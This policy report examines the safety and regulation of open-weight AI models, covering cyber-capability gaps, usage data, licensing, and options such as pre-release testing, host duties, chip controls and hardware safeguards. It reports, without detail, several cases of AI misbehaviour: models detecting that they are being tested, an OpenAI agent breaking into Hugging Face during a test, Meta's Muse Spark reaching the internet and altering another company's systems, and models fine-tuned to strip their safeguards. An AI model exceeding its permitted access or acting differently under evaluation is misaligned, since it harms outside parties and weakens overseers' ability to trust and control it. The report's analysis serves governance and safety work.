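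Better tools could also make a published model more dangerous. Nobody has properly tested whether a large model that lacks dangerous knowledge remains much less useful to an attacker when it can search the web. Tools might compensate for some of the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss in August 2025, so the same weights might perform better in 2026 than they did in the original tests. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which software that divided work between several agents improved results.

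Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less convincing. They recommend testing again after any significant change to a model's training, tools or release mode.

Many of these problems affect tests of hosted models too, but a host can still act on a worrying result that comes after release.

### Whether a higher threshold would amount to a ban

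The gpt-oss study shows that a developer can produce stronger evidence before publishing a capable model. The work is expensive and needs skills that a university laboratory may lack, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can meet those requirements more easily. If regulators accept such a study, a higher threshold does not ban open weights in general.

Requiring a worst-case test could amount to a ban on publishing models that are already dangerous. A developer can pass by showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability even after an expert team has tried to bring it out. If the model has the ability, the case for publication depends on the safeguards in the weights, and no current method can show that these will withstand a skilled attacker. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High capability and that safe releases would then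 need new methods.

The number of models a higher threshold would block depends on where regulators set the danger level. Kimi K3 is a difficult case because it was much weaker at hacking than the best closed models but stronger than any earlier open one, and its safeguards did not hinder its use for hacking. A regulator concerned only with reliable attacks on well-defended networks might have allowed publication, while one that wanted to prevent any clear increase in freely available hacking ability would have refused.

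A threshold could also become a ban if regulators demanded more certainty than the science can provide. None of these studies measures how often a test misses dangerous models. The gpt-oss result covers only one model, so it cannot show how reliable the method is in general. Regulators would have to accept expert judgment for now or block almost every powerful open release.

Tse and colleagues recommend full publication only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and altered versions. For models with intermediate risk, they suggest staged release, access for approved researchers, or hosting the model while evaluation continues. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also added safeguards against malicious requests. Such measures help while a model is hosted,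 but they are weak evidence that its weights will be safe to publish afterwards.

A developer might also host a full model and publish a version without its most dangerous abilities. Researchers are working on training methods that confine such abilities to a part of the model that the developer can remove before release. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale so far. If it works in larger models, a strict threshold would block fewer open releases, though users of the open version would lose the removed abilities.

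## Field data on how open models spread and who runs them

Laboratory tests measure what a published model can do, but not how many people run it or whether any company can see their requests. Field data from 2026 provide some evidence on both, covering how soon open models match closed ones, how widely copies and altered versions have spread, and how much use still passes through a company that a regulator could find.

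### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. It matched open models with closed models that had about the same scores, then compared release dates. In one set of tests, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on these tasks, which gives the lower figure of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. In longer attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

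UK AISI trusts its results from short tasks more than those from simulated networks, because it has few such networks. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune them for peak performance. The closed models it compared them with date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and its estimate does not predict how soon an open model will match those gains.

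In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models and puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier, at the upper end of the range. The two organisations used different tests, so the newer figure does not prove that the gap has widened since July, but it gives no sign that the gap is still closing.

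Open models are closer to closed ones in general ability. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to the release of an open model that matched it. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

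The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why the cyber gap might be larger. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would learn little about attacks. If that is right, safeguards on a hosted model also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. This explanation fits the test results but is unconfirmed.

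Rules for hosted models can, on their own, keep a new hacking ability away from casual attackers for only about six months, until an open model offers the same ability without the controls.

### Copies and altered versions

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Total downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Moonshot, Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

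Automated downloads inflate these download counts, especially for small models, but the counts also miss some use. A company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds only one download, and copies from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, aren't counted.

People also publish altered versions. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers have also found versions trained for malicious tasks. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found just over three million model repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. These altered models are probably a tiny share of that total, but one good version is enough for everyone who wants it. Public counts also miss versions that their makers keep private.

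The number of altered models can't be read as a count of crimes, because some people doing lawful work, such as investigating an attack, also want a model that never refuses.

### Misuse that leaves a record

The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators can find these images in circulation even if nobody saw the model produce them. Malicious code is rarely as useful as evidence, because it may contain no sign of which model wrote it, or that a model wrote it at all.

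Hosted models leave better records of their use than open-weight models do, and hosts can publish what they find in them. The agent that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, a closed developer, but it was running in the company's own test and no customer had misused it, so the case is little evidence of whether criminals prefer hosted or open-weight models.

Hugging Face's use of an open model in its defence started an argument. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replied that a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. One successful defence by a skilled technology company is not enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

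The difference in records biases any comparison of misuse. Suppose hosts detect half of the misuse on their services, but only 1 percent of misuse on private copies is discovered. If the public record then showed 100 hosted cases and two private ones, the true number would be 200 for each. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the true numbers can't be calculated from published cases.

Hosts' records can also include blocked attempts, which did no harm, and companies can choose which cases to publish. A short list of incidents with open models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, but it doesn't justify assuming a large amount of hidden harm either.

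### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Few people can run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of widely used software for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 graphics processors or eight of AMD's MI355X. With Nvidia's B200, the minimum is 16. According to Spheron (2026), which rents out processors, eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, about 25 gigabytes less than the model needs to load. Running it on the older H100 takes 32 processors.

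Spheron's price for eight B300s on 12 November was $53.92 an hour, or about $1,300 a day. This was a "spot" price, for spare capacity that a customer can usually lose at short notice. Someone who can accept very slow output can use ordinary server memory instead. Featherless, a hosting company, calculates a theoretical limit of about 11 tokens a second for this approach, with real speeds well below that. It considers this good enough for overnight jobs but not for an agent.

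| Way to run Kimi K3 | What the user needs | Who can see the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service or an inference host | An account | The host |
| Rented processors | About $54 an hour for eight B300s | Normally only the user |
| The user's own processors | For example, eight B300s or 16 B200s | Only the user |
| Ordinary server memory | Enough memory for 1.56 terabytes of weights, and patience | Only the user |

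Featherless says almost nobody can serve Kimi K3, but it sells access to open models, so it has an interest in saying this. Running the model privately costs $1,300 a day, which a curious teenager can't afford but a successful ransomware gang can. A gang that rents processors still deals with a company, but that company may know only who is paying and how many machines they use.

Hosts are also much cheaper than a private cluster for occasional use. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's advertised price, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each cost about $85. People who don't mind a host seeing what they do have good reason to use one, so those with something to hide will make up a larger share of private cluster users than of host users, as will hospitals, banks and others with confidential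 data.

### How much use still passes through a company

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the inference host Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. This comparison overstates Fireworks' relative volume, because the figures are months apart and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT. Even so, a large amount of open-model use clearly passes through at least one identifiable company.

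OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and hosts, ranks models by use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those came from China. But open models accounted for only about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's summary of the report's first edition.

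OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users. The data leave out, for example, a bank with its own contract with OpenAI or Fireworks and anyone running a private copy of a model. Qwen accounted for almost half of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi led open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2026, with 31.1 and 27.2 percent of the tokens. A likely reason is that people run Qwen's small models themselves and use hosts for the large ones. Lambert and Brand had data on only the ten most-used open models for each month, so a developer with many moderately popular models could be missing.

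These sources can't show what share of all open-model use passes through a company. OpenRouter's data covers only tokens that did, and people who run private copies don't report their use. For a model the size of Kimi K3, hardware is expensive enough that hosts probably handle most of the use.

Small models can run on people's own devices. An eight-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. No host can monitor that use. Much of the use of small models probably falls outside any rule for services, although some people reach them through hosts.

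Small models are also weaker. Mozilla found that the best open model that can run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leading model on a general index, while the best that can run on a single server scored 10 points below. For now, the models that are hardest to supervise are also the least capable. That protection could shrink if developers keep making small models more capable.

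Businesses have practical reasons to prefer a host, which takes on much of the burden of running a model. In a SlashData survey, 79 percent of developers who were adding AI to their products used open models, but only 51 percent of those had them in live use. Developers commonly complained about maintenance, infrastructure costs and the difficulty of deployment. Among professional developers, the rate of live use for closed models rose from 54 percent at small firms to 73 percent at large ones, while the rate for open models stayed between 53 and 57 percent, which suggests that a large budget does not remove the burden.

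Regulators could identify the largest hosts without much trouble. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Businesses that use the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners are exempt. Moonshot should therefore know which larger companies host the model lawfully. Companies that use the model only internally don't need the agreement.

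### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check whether developers publish required information more easily than they can check private use, but some published figures are unreliable. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, writes that 97 percent of Chinese open models use permissive licences, only 12 percent disclose basic training data, and 88 percent are accessible in the EU. The article, a guest contribution to the website Euro Prospects, does not name the audit behind these figures, the models audited or the method. Without an original source, the figures cannot show how many developers comply with the AI Act.

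The article is also wrong about what the 12 percent would mean. The Act's open-source exemption does not depend on disclosing training data, yet the article treats missing training data as a gap between these models and the Act's definition of open source. Summarizing training content is a separate duty, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. When the article appeared in April 2026, the developer of an older model could therefore have disclosed nothing about its data without yet breaking that rule.

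Other evidence on training data is mixed. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full data recipe, though the EU's summary requires much less than that. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published in Tech Policy Press by researchers who developed a way to assess these summaries, says that open-source developers lead in transparency. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, supported that research, and the developers the article praises may be more open than a typical company that publishes only weights.

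*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of AI licences, warns that a permissive label does not guarantee the rights it describes, because the licence files and notices are what count legally. A licence figure like 97 percent could therefore be far too high if it was based on labels.

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded models. Nearly all of them (99.6 percent) had a model card, the page that describes a model, and 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2 percent had an acceptable-use policy. The safety text was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of any testing. A keyword search found mentions of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the cards for 256 models, but this method cannot distinguish a serious evaluation from a disclaimer.

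Chae and colleagues found almost no statistical link between a model's downloads and how much governance information its model card contained, but the developer's identity mattered a great deal. Meta's and Google's cards contained more safety terms than Qwen's. User demand has evidently not pushed the most popular developers to document their models better.

Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences do not refer to it. Most Qwen models in the sample use the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights and does not limit what the models can be used for. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a separate policy, and that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Alibaba's restrictions on Qwen, one of the world's most-downloaded model families, may therefore have little legal force.

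The AI Act rarely comes up on Hugging Face. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched about 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and apps, along with discussions and records of changes, and found just over 1,500 that referred to it. In the descriptions, developers mostly claimed compliance or assigned responsibility, sometimes to whoever used the model next, and rarely explained how they complied. Some said the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose, which may well be true of many small models.

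More developers may comply with the Act than mention it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted only records in English, and a developer can publish the required documents without naming the Act. Their count also ended about a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, which left developers little time to respond.

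## Proposals for binding open releases

Rules will probably be needed to produce better evidence about the safety of open models. Lawmakers could apply them to developers before release, to download sites and inference hosts, to businesses that use a model, to the supply of chips and cloud computing, and to people who misuse a model or possess a forbidden one. These options can be compared by whether they act before publication, while someone can still withhold the weights, and whether there is someone the authorities can compel. It also matters whether they work on weights published abroad and how much useful openness they would sacrifice.

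### Testing developers before release

In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei praised industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and thought tests should settle whether an open model is riskier than a closed one. In August, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei also backed a body like FINRA, through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers, and said that good rules could "leave room for open-weights models".

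The idea predates Amodei's post. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government define which models need testing before their weights become widely available. Third Way, a Washington think tank, wants an independent evaluation of every frontier model before its release in the United States.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) uses Meta as an example to argue that hosted and open-weight models should undergo the same testing before release. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less thoroughly just because anyone will be able to download it.

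Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy thinks reviews will achieve little unless models that fail are banned, while Özcan and colleagues would also allow restricted access. A US testing requirement would probably need an act of Congress, because Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, as ComplexDiscovery notes.

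The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out a weakness in one framework for mandatory testing. CAISI would evaluate models but could not block them, and the developer could go ahead with a release if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's staffing and tools allowed. This may be tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer keeps control of it while CAISI finishes the evaluation. For open weights, it would make more sense for a late evaluation to delay publication, at least for a limited time, although in the United States the delay would face First Amendment objections.

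Anthropic has never published weights, so it could profit from rules that slow its open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that Anthropic already pays for evaluators, lawyers and lobbyists, and that a legal requirement would turn this cost into an advantage. The essay notes that Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. But its author also used GLM-5.2 to carry out a complete software exploit, which is a good reason to test such models.

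Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), replied that Amodei opposes a ban on open models but wants to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. Masnick objected most to the proposed crackdown on distillation, arguing that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He was less critical of testing, accepting that it matters but expecting mandatory tests to become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

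The argument about distillation is strong on misuse, but Amodei's main reason for the crackdown is to stop authoritarian governments from catching up with the United States. Slower distillation might also give defenders more time before an open model matches a closed one. Whether tests would shut out small developers depends on who has to take them. If a test cost $2 million, a company that had spent hundreds of millions on training could easily pay, but a university probably could not. An exemption for weaker models would answer much of Masnick's objection if lawmakers updated it as small developers' models improved.

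Foreign developers are a bigger difficulty. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective and China's government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

### A safe harbour for tested releases

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose rewarding developers for publishing tested weights. They note that the leading American laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour to cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under their proposal, any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, and each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

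American open releases are currently voluntary and one-off, so developers of other products cannot plan around them. Chinese models fill the gap and are cheap, partly because many hosts compete to sell access to the same public weights. Gupta and colleagues also cite independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones.

The safe harbour would increase openness while keeping a test before publication. It would probably leave the most advanced models closed, because Gupta and colleagues want a wider range of open models below the frontier. Regulators could also enforce the bargain simply, by withdrawing the antitrust protection from a laboratory that broke it.

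But the scheme would bind only laboratories that wanted the protection, and others could still publish untested weights. A fixed schedule might also pressure evaluators, because failing a model would mean missing a release date. The scheme would have no direct effect on foreign weights, though a good American model might attract some of their users.

### Duties on download sites and hosts

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. A law could require inference hosts to monitor use, report incidents, close abusive accounts and drop models that fail a test. These duties could apply wherever the weights came from. Such a law could cover many companies, since Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks can all host Chinese models in the United States. Hosts probably handle most use of the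 largest models, but much use of small ones never passes through them.

Laws can also regulate download sites, as California's AB 853 will from January 2027 for image, video and audio systems that do not mark their output. MacCarthy wants a much broader rule. The US government would outlaw any model that failed its safety assessment, and sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Google would have to stop supplying it. MacCarthy expects this to drive the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would find it as unattractive as other goods on the dark web.

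That is plausible for casual users but too optimistic about skilled ones. A file on ModelScope would stay available in China, and people with copies could pass them on directly. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control, which works even though some criminals still get guns, but model files can be copied freely and guns cannot. MacCarthy accepts that the real gap is companies and customers outside US jurisdiction.

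A duty on download sites usually takes effect after publication, but it could start earlier. For example, Hugging Face displayed a countdown to Kimi K3's release, and a law could have required the site to keep the files offline until evaluators had tested the model. Moonshot could still have published the files elsewhere, but casual users might not have found them.

Removing one dangerous model burdens users little, since they can still download the others. Checking the identity of everyone who downloads a model would burden them much more. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require such checks and so destroy "the core of open access".

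Another idea under discussion, according to Lawfare, was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A rule based on nationality would penalise a company for hosting a harmless Chinese translation model but not for hosting a dangerous American one. Liability would fit the risk better if it depended on a failed test or on a host's failure to act on known misuse.

### Limits on business use

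In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei rejected the idea, although it would probably have helped Anthropic. He wrote that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition without reducing misuse, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could carry out a ban on open-weight models, and what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The Atlantic Council raises practical questions about how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or an altered version hosted in Europe.

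Existing legal tools are poorly suited to banning the use of Chinese open-weight models. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. SiliconANGLE calls this an effective ban on using their models without a licence, which seems too strong. ComplexDiscovery explains that an Entity List designation would mainly affect exports to the laboratory, whereas sanctions could restrict Americans' transactions with it. A hospital that downloads free weights from Hugging Face exports nothing to Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory, and pays it nothing, so officials would probably need a new rule to forbid the hospital from running them.

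A new rule could be enforced effectively against large companies, which have auditors, contracts and reputations to protect, but it would be much harder to enforce against a small firm with its own server. It would also greatly reduce useful openness. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised cybersecurity testing among the professional uses of open models.

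The best argument for limiting business use is that it might persuade foreign developers to accept tests. MacCarthy proposes requiring every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with US safety rules to gain access to the American market. Moonshot's licence requires larger hosts to sign an agreement with the company, so Moonshot would have something to lose if American hosts could not offer Kimi K3. A developer that earned nothing from American users would have less reason to comply.

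### Chips and cloud computing

Khawam's case for export controls depends on finding the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because US export rules do not cover them. Advanced chips are a better one because they are physical goods, a few companies make them, and a laboratory needs thousands of them before it has any weights to publish.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses this chokepoint. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to obtain a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must both check who owns or controls their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting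 GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying companies based in the United States. BIS considers these countries especially likely to be transit points for diverted chips. In July, Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand.

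Chip controls take effect long before a model is published, and they can affect a laboratory in Beijing that US officials could not order to run a test. Amodei supports them mainly to limit the power of authoritarian governments, but adds that they hold back models beyond the reach of US law. However, they make training harder for every covered company, whether its models are dangerous or safe and whether or not it plans to publish them. Since many of the best open models are Chinese, users elsewhere may get fewer of them, or get them later.

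Companies also get around chip controls. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. The controls can delay a model or raise its cost, but they have no effect on weights that are already public.

### The hardware remedy in *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes proposes that governments require verifiable safeguards in chips and let model weights circulate widely, instead of denying chips to some countries. Gomes lists five threats and the controls that might reduce each.

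| Threat | Hardware | Software | Institutions | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards by fine-tuning | Signed records of training; limits on unverified computing | Tests before release and after changes | Required adversarial testing | Product liability for those who deploy altered models |
| Extracting or distilling a model | Protected storage for weights | Watermarks and fingerprints | Registries of a model's origin | Intellectual property claims |
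| Secret large-scale use | Checks built into chips | Metering and monitoring | Audits and reporting | Liability for platforms |
| Evading sanctions | Location checks on chips | None listed | Export enforcement | Penalties for suppliers and intermediaries |
| Large-scale misuse | Limits on unverified computing | Output filters and use limits | Safety standards and incident reports | Criminal and civil liability |

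The map supports Gomes's claim that no single kind of control is enough. It also shows that many software controls depend on a host. Someone with a private copy can leave out the meter and the output filter, which is why Gomes emphasizes hardware so heavily.

The main hardware proposal is FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees. A tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip would contain a second processor that checked whether the owner was following agreed rules. Gomes suggests starting with three:

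1. Chips create a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing.
2. The most capable models run only as verified instances, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
3. Chips confirm their compliance at regular intervals and lose some of their abilities if they miss a check.

FlexHEG is still a proposal, but some related technology exists. Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine. Most run on ordinary processors, but Gomes cites tests in which graphics processors ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors on average. Nvidia is extending this protection to graphics processors. Gomes also cites a system that can safely move a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, but that result covers only programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored state, and Kimi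 K3's weights are about 100 million times as large.

Gomes acknowledges most of these limits. Older chips would stay in use for years without the new safeguards, but Gomes argues that rules for new products can work gradually, as they did in the phase-out of leaded petrol. Gomes considers adoption by chip makers a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

Two problems would remain even if the hardware existed. The first rule would miss the small fine-tuning runs that remove safeguards, unless the threshold were low enough to record a vast number of harmless runs too. The second rule would make open models much less useful, because people could no longer copy them freely and run them without permission. For the most capable models, the rules would come close to turning open weights back into a controlled product.

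### Penalties for harmful use or possession

Criminal law already covers someone who uses a private copy of a model to attack a hospital. It places no burden on lawful users, but it applies only after a crime or an attempted one, and the police have to find the offender. Penalties may deter a company employee with a career to lose, but they will do little to deter a ransomware gang in a country that will not extradite its members.

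A ban on possession would let authorities act before an attack. MacCarthy, who wants to outlaw models that fail their assessments, points out that governments already forbid child sexual abuse material even though some offenders still obtain it. But that material has no legitimate use, whereas a hacking model can help a defender find the same flaws an attacker would. A possession law would need exceptions for security firms and researchers, and probably for people who downloaded the model before the ban.

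Defining the forbidden item would also be hard. A law could identify the original file by its digital fingerprint, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the fingerprint. A broader definition, such as any model that can help with a serious cyberattack, would leave ordinary users unsure whether their copies were legal. A narrower offence, such as knowingly supplying a dangerous model to someone who plans an attack, would avoid much of this difficulty.

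Other controls can make an attack harder without restricting the model. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that people who want to make biological or similar weapons also need practical expertise, materials and laboratory access, and that companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA. These controls work whether the advice came from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook. Amodei fears that capable models could help people quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, while defences would take years. If Amodei is right, controls on materials will offer less protection than the Wilson Center expects.

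### A foreign model, a domestic host and a private copy

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that is unusually good at exploiting software flaws. A host in Virginia sells access to it, and someone in Ohio downloads a compressed copy to attack a hospital. The table shows what US authorities could do at each step.

| Point of control | Does it act before publication? | Whom can US authorities compel? | Effect on this model | Useful openness lost |
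|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the developer | Yes | Nobody, unless the laboratory wants access to the US market | None without cooperation from the laboratory or China | Little, if only the strongest models need tests |
| Download sites and hosts | Sometimes | Hugging Face and the Virginia host | They can withdraw it, but the Ohio copy keeps working | Little for one failed model, much more with identity checks for everyone |
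| Business use | No | The host and other US companies | Lawful business use ends | High, as harmless uses end too |
| Chips and cloud | Yes, before training | Chip exporters, data centres and cloud companies | Training may take longer or cost more | Fewer or later open models, including safe ones |
| Use or possession | No | The Ohio user, once identified | Possible arrest and punishment | None for misuse, high for a broad possession ban |

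Once the weights are public, the authorities would have the most success regulating the host. A law could require the host to submit the model for testing before selling access. The evaluators would have the full weights, so they could fine-tune the model as an attacker would. If the model failed, the host would have to stop offering it and Hugging Face would have to remove the files. But the tests might take weeks, and the Ohio user would already have a copy.

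That user would then face only criminal law and the hospital's own defences. The police might find a payment record if the user had rented processors to run the model, but there would be no such record if the model was small enough to run on a home computer.

If the laboratory were in California, a testing law could stop the release before either the host or the Ohio user obtained the weights. Only China's government could impose the same test on a laboratory in Beijing. It already has part of the procedure, since officials could ask for test results on the registration form for its October export notice. MacCarthy suggested that the United States bring up the control of dangerous models in talks with China due to begin in September, and offer access to the American market as an incentive.
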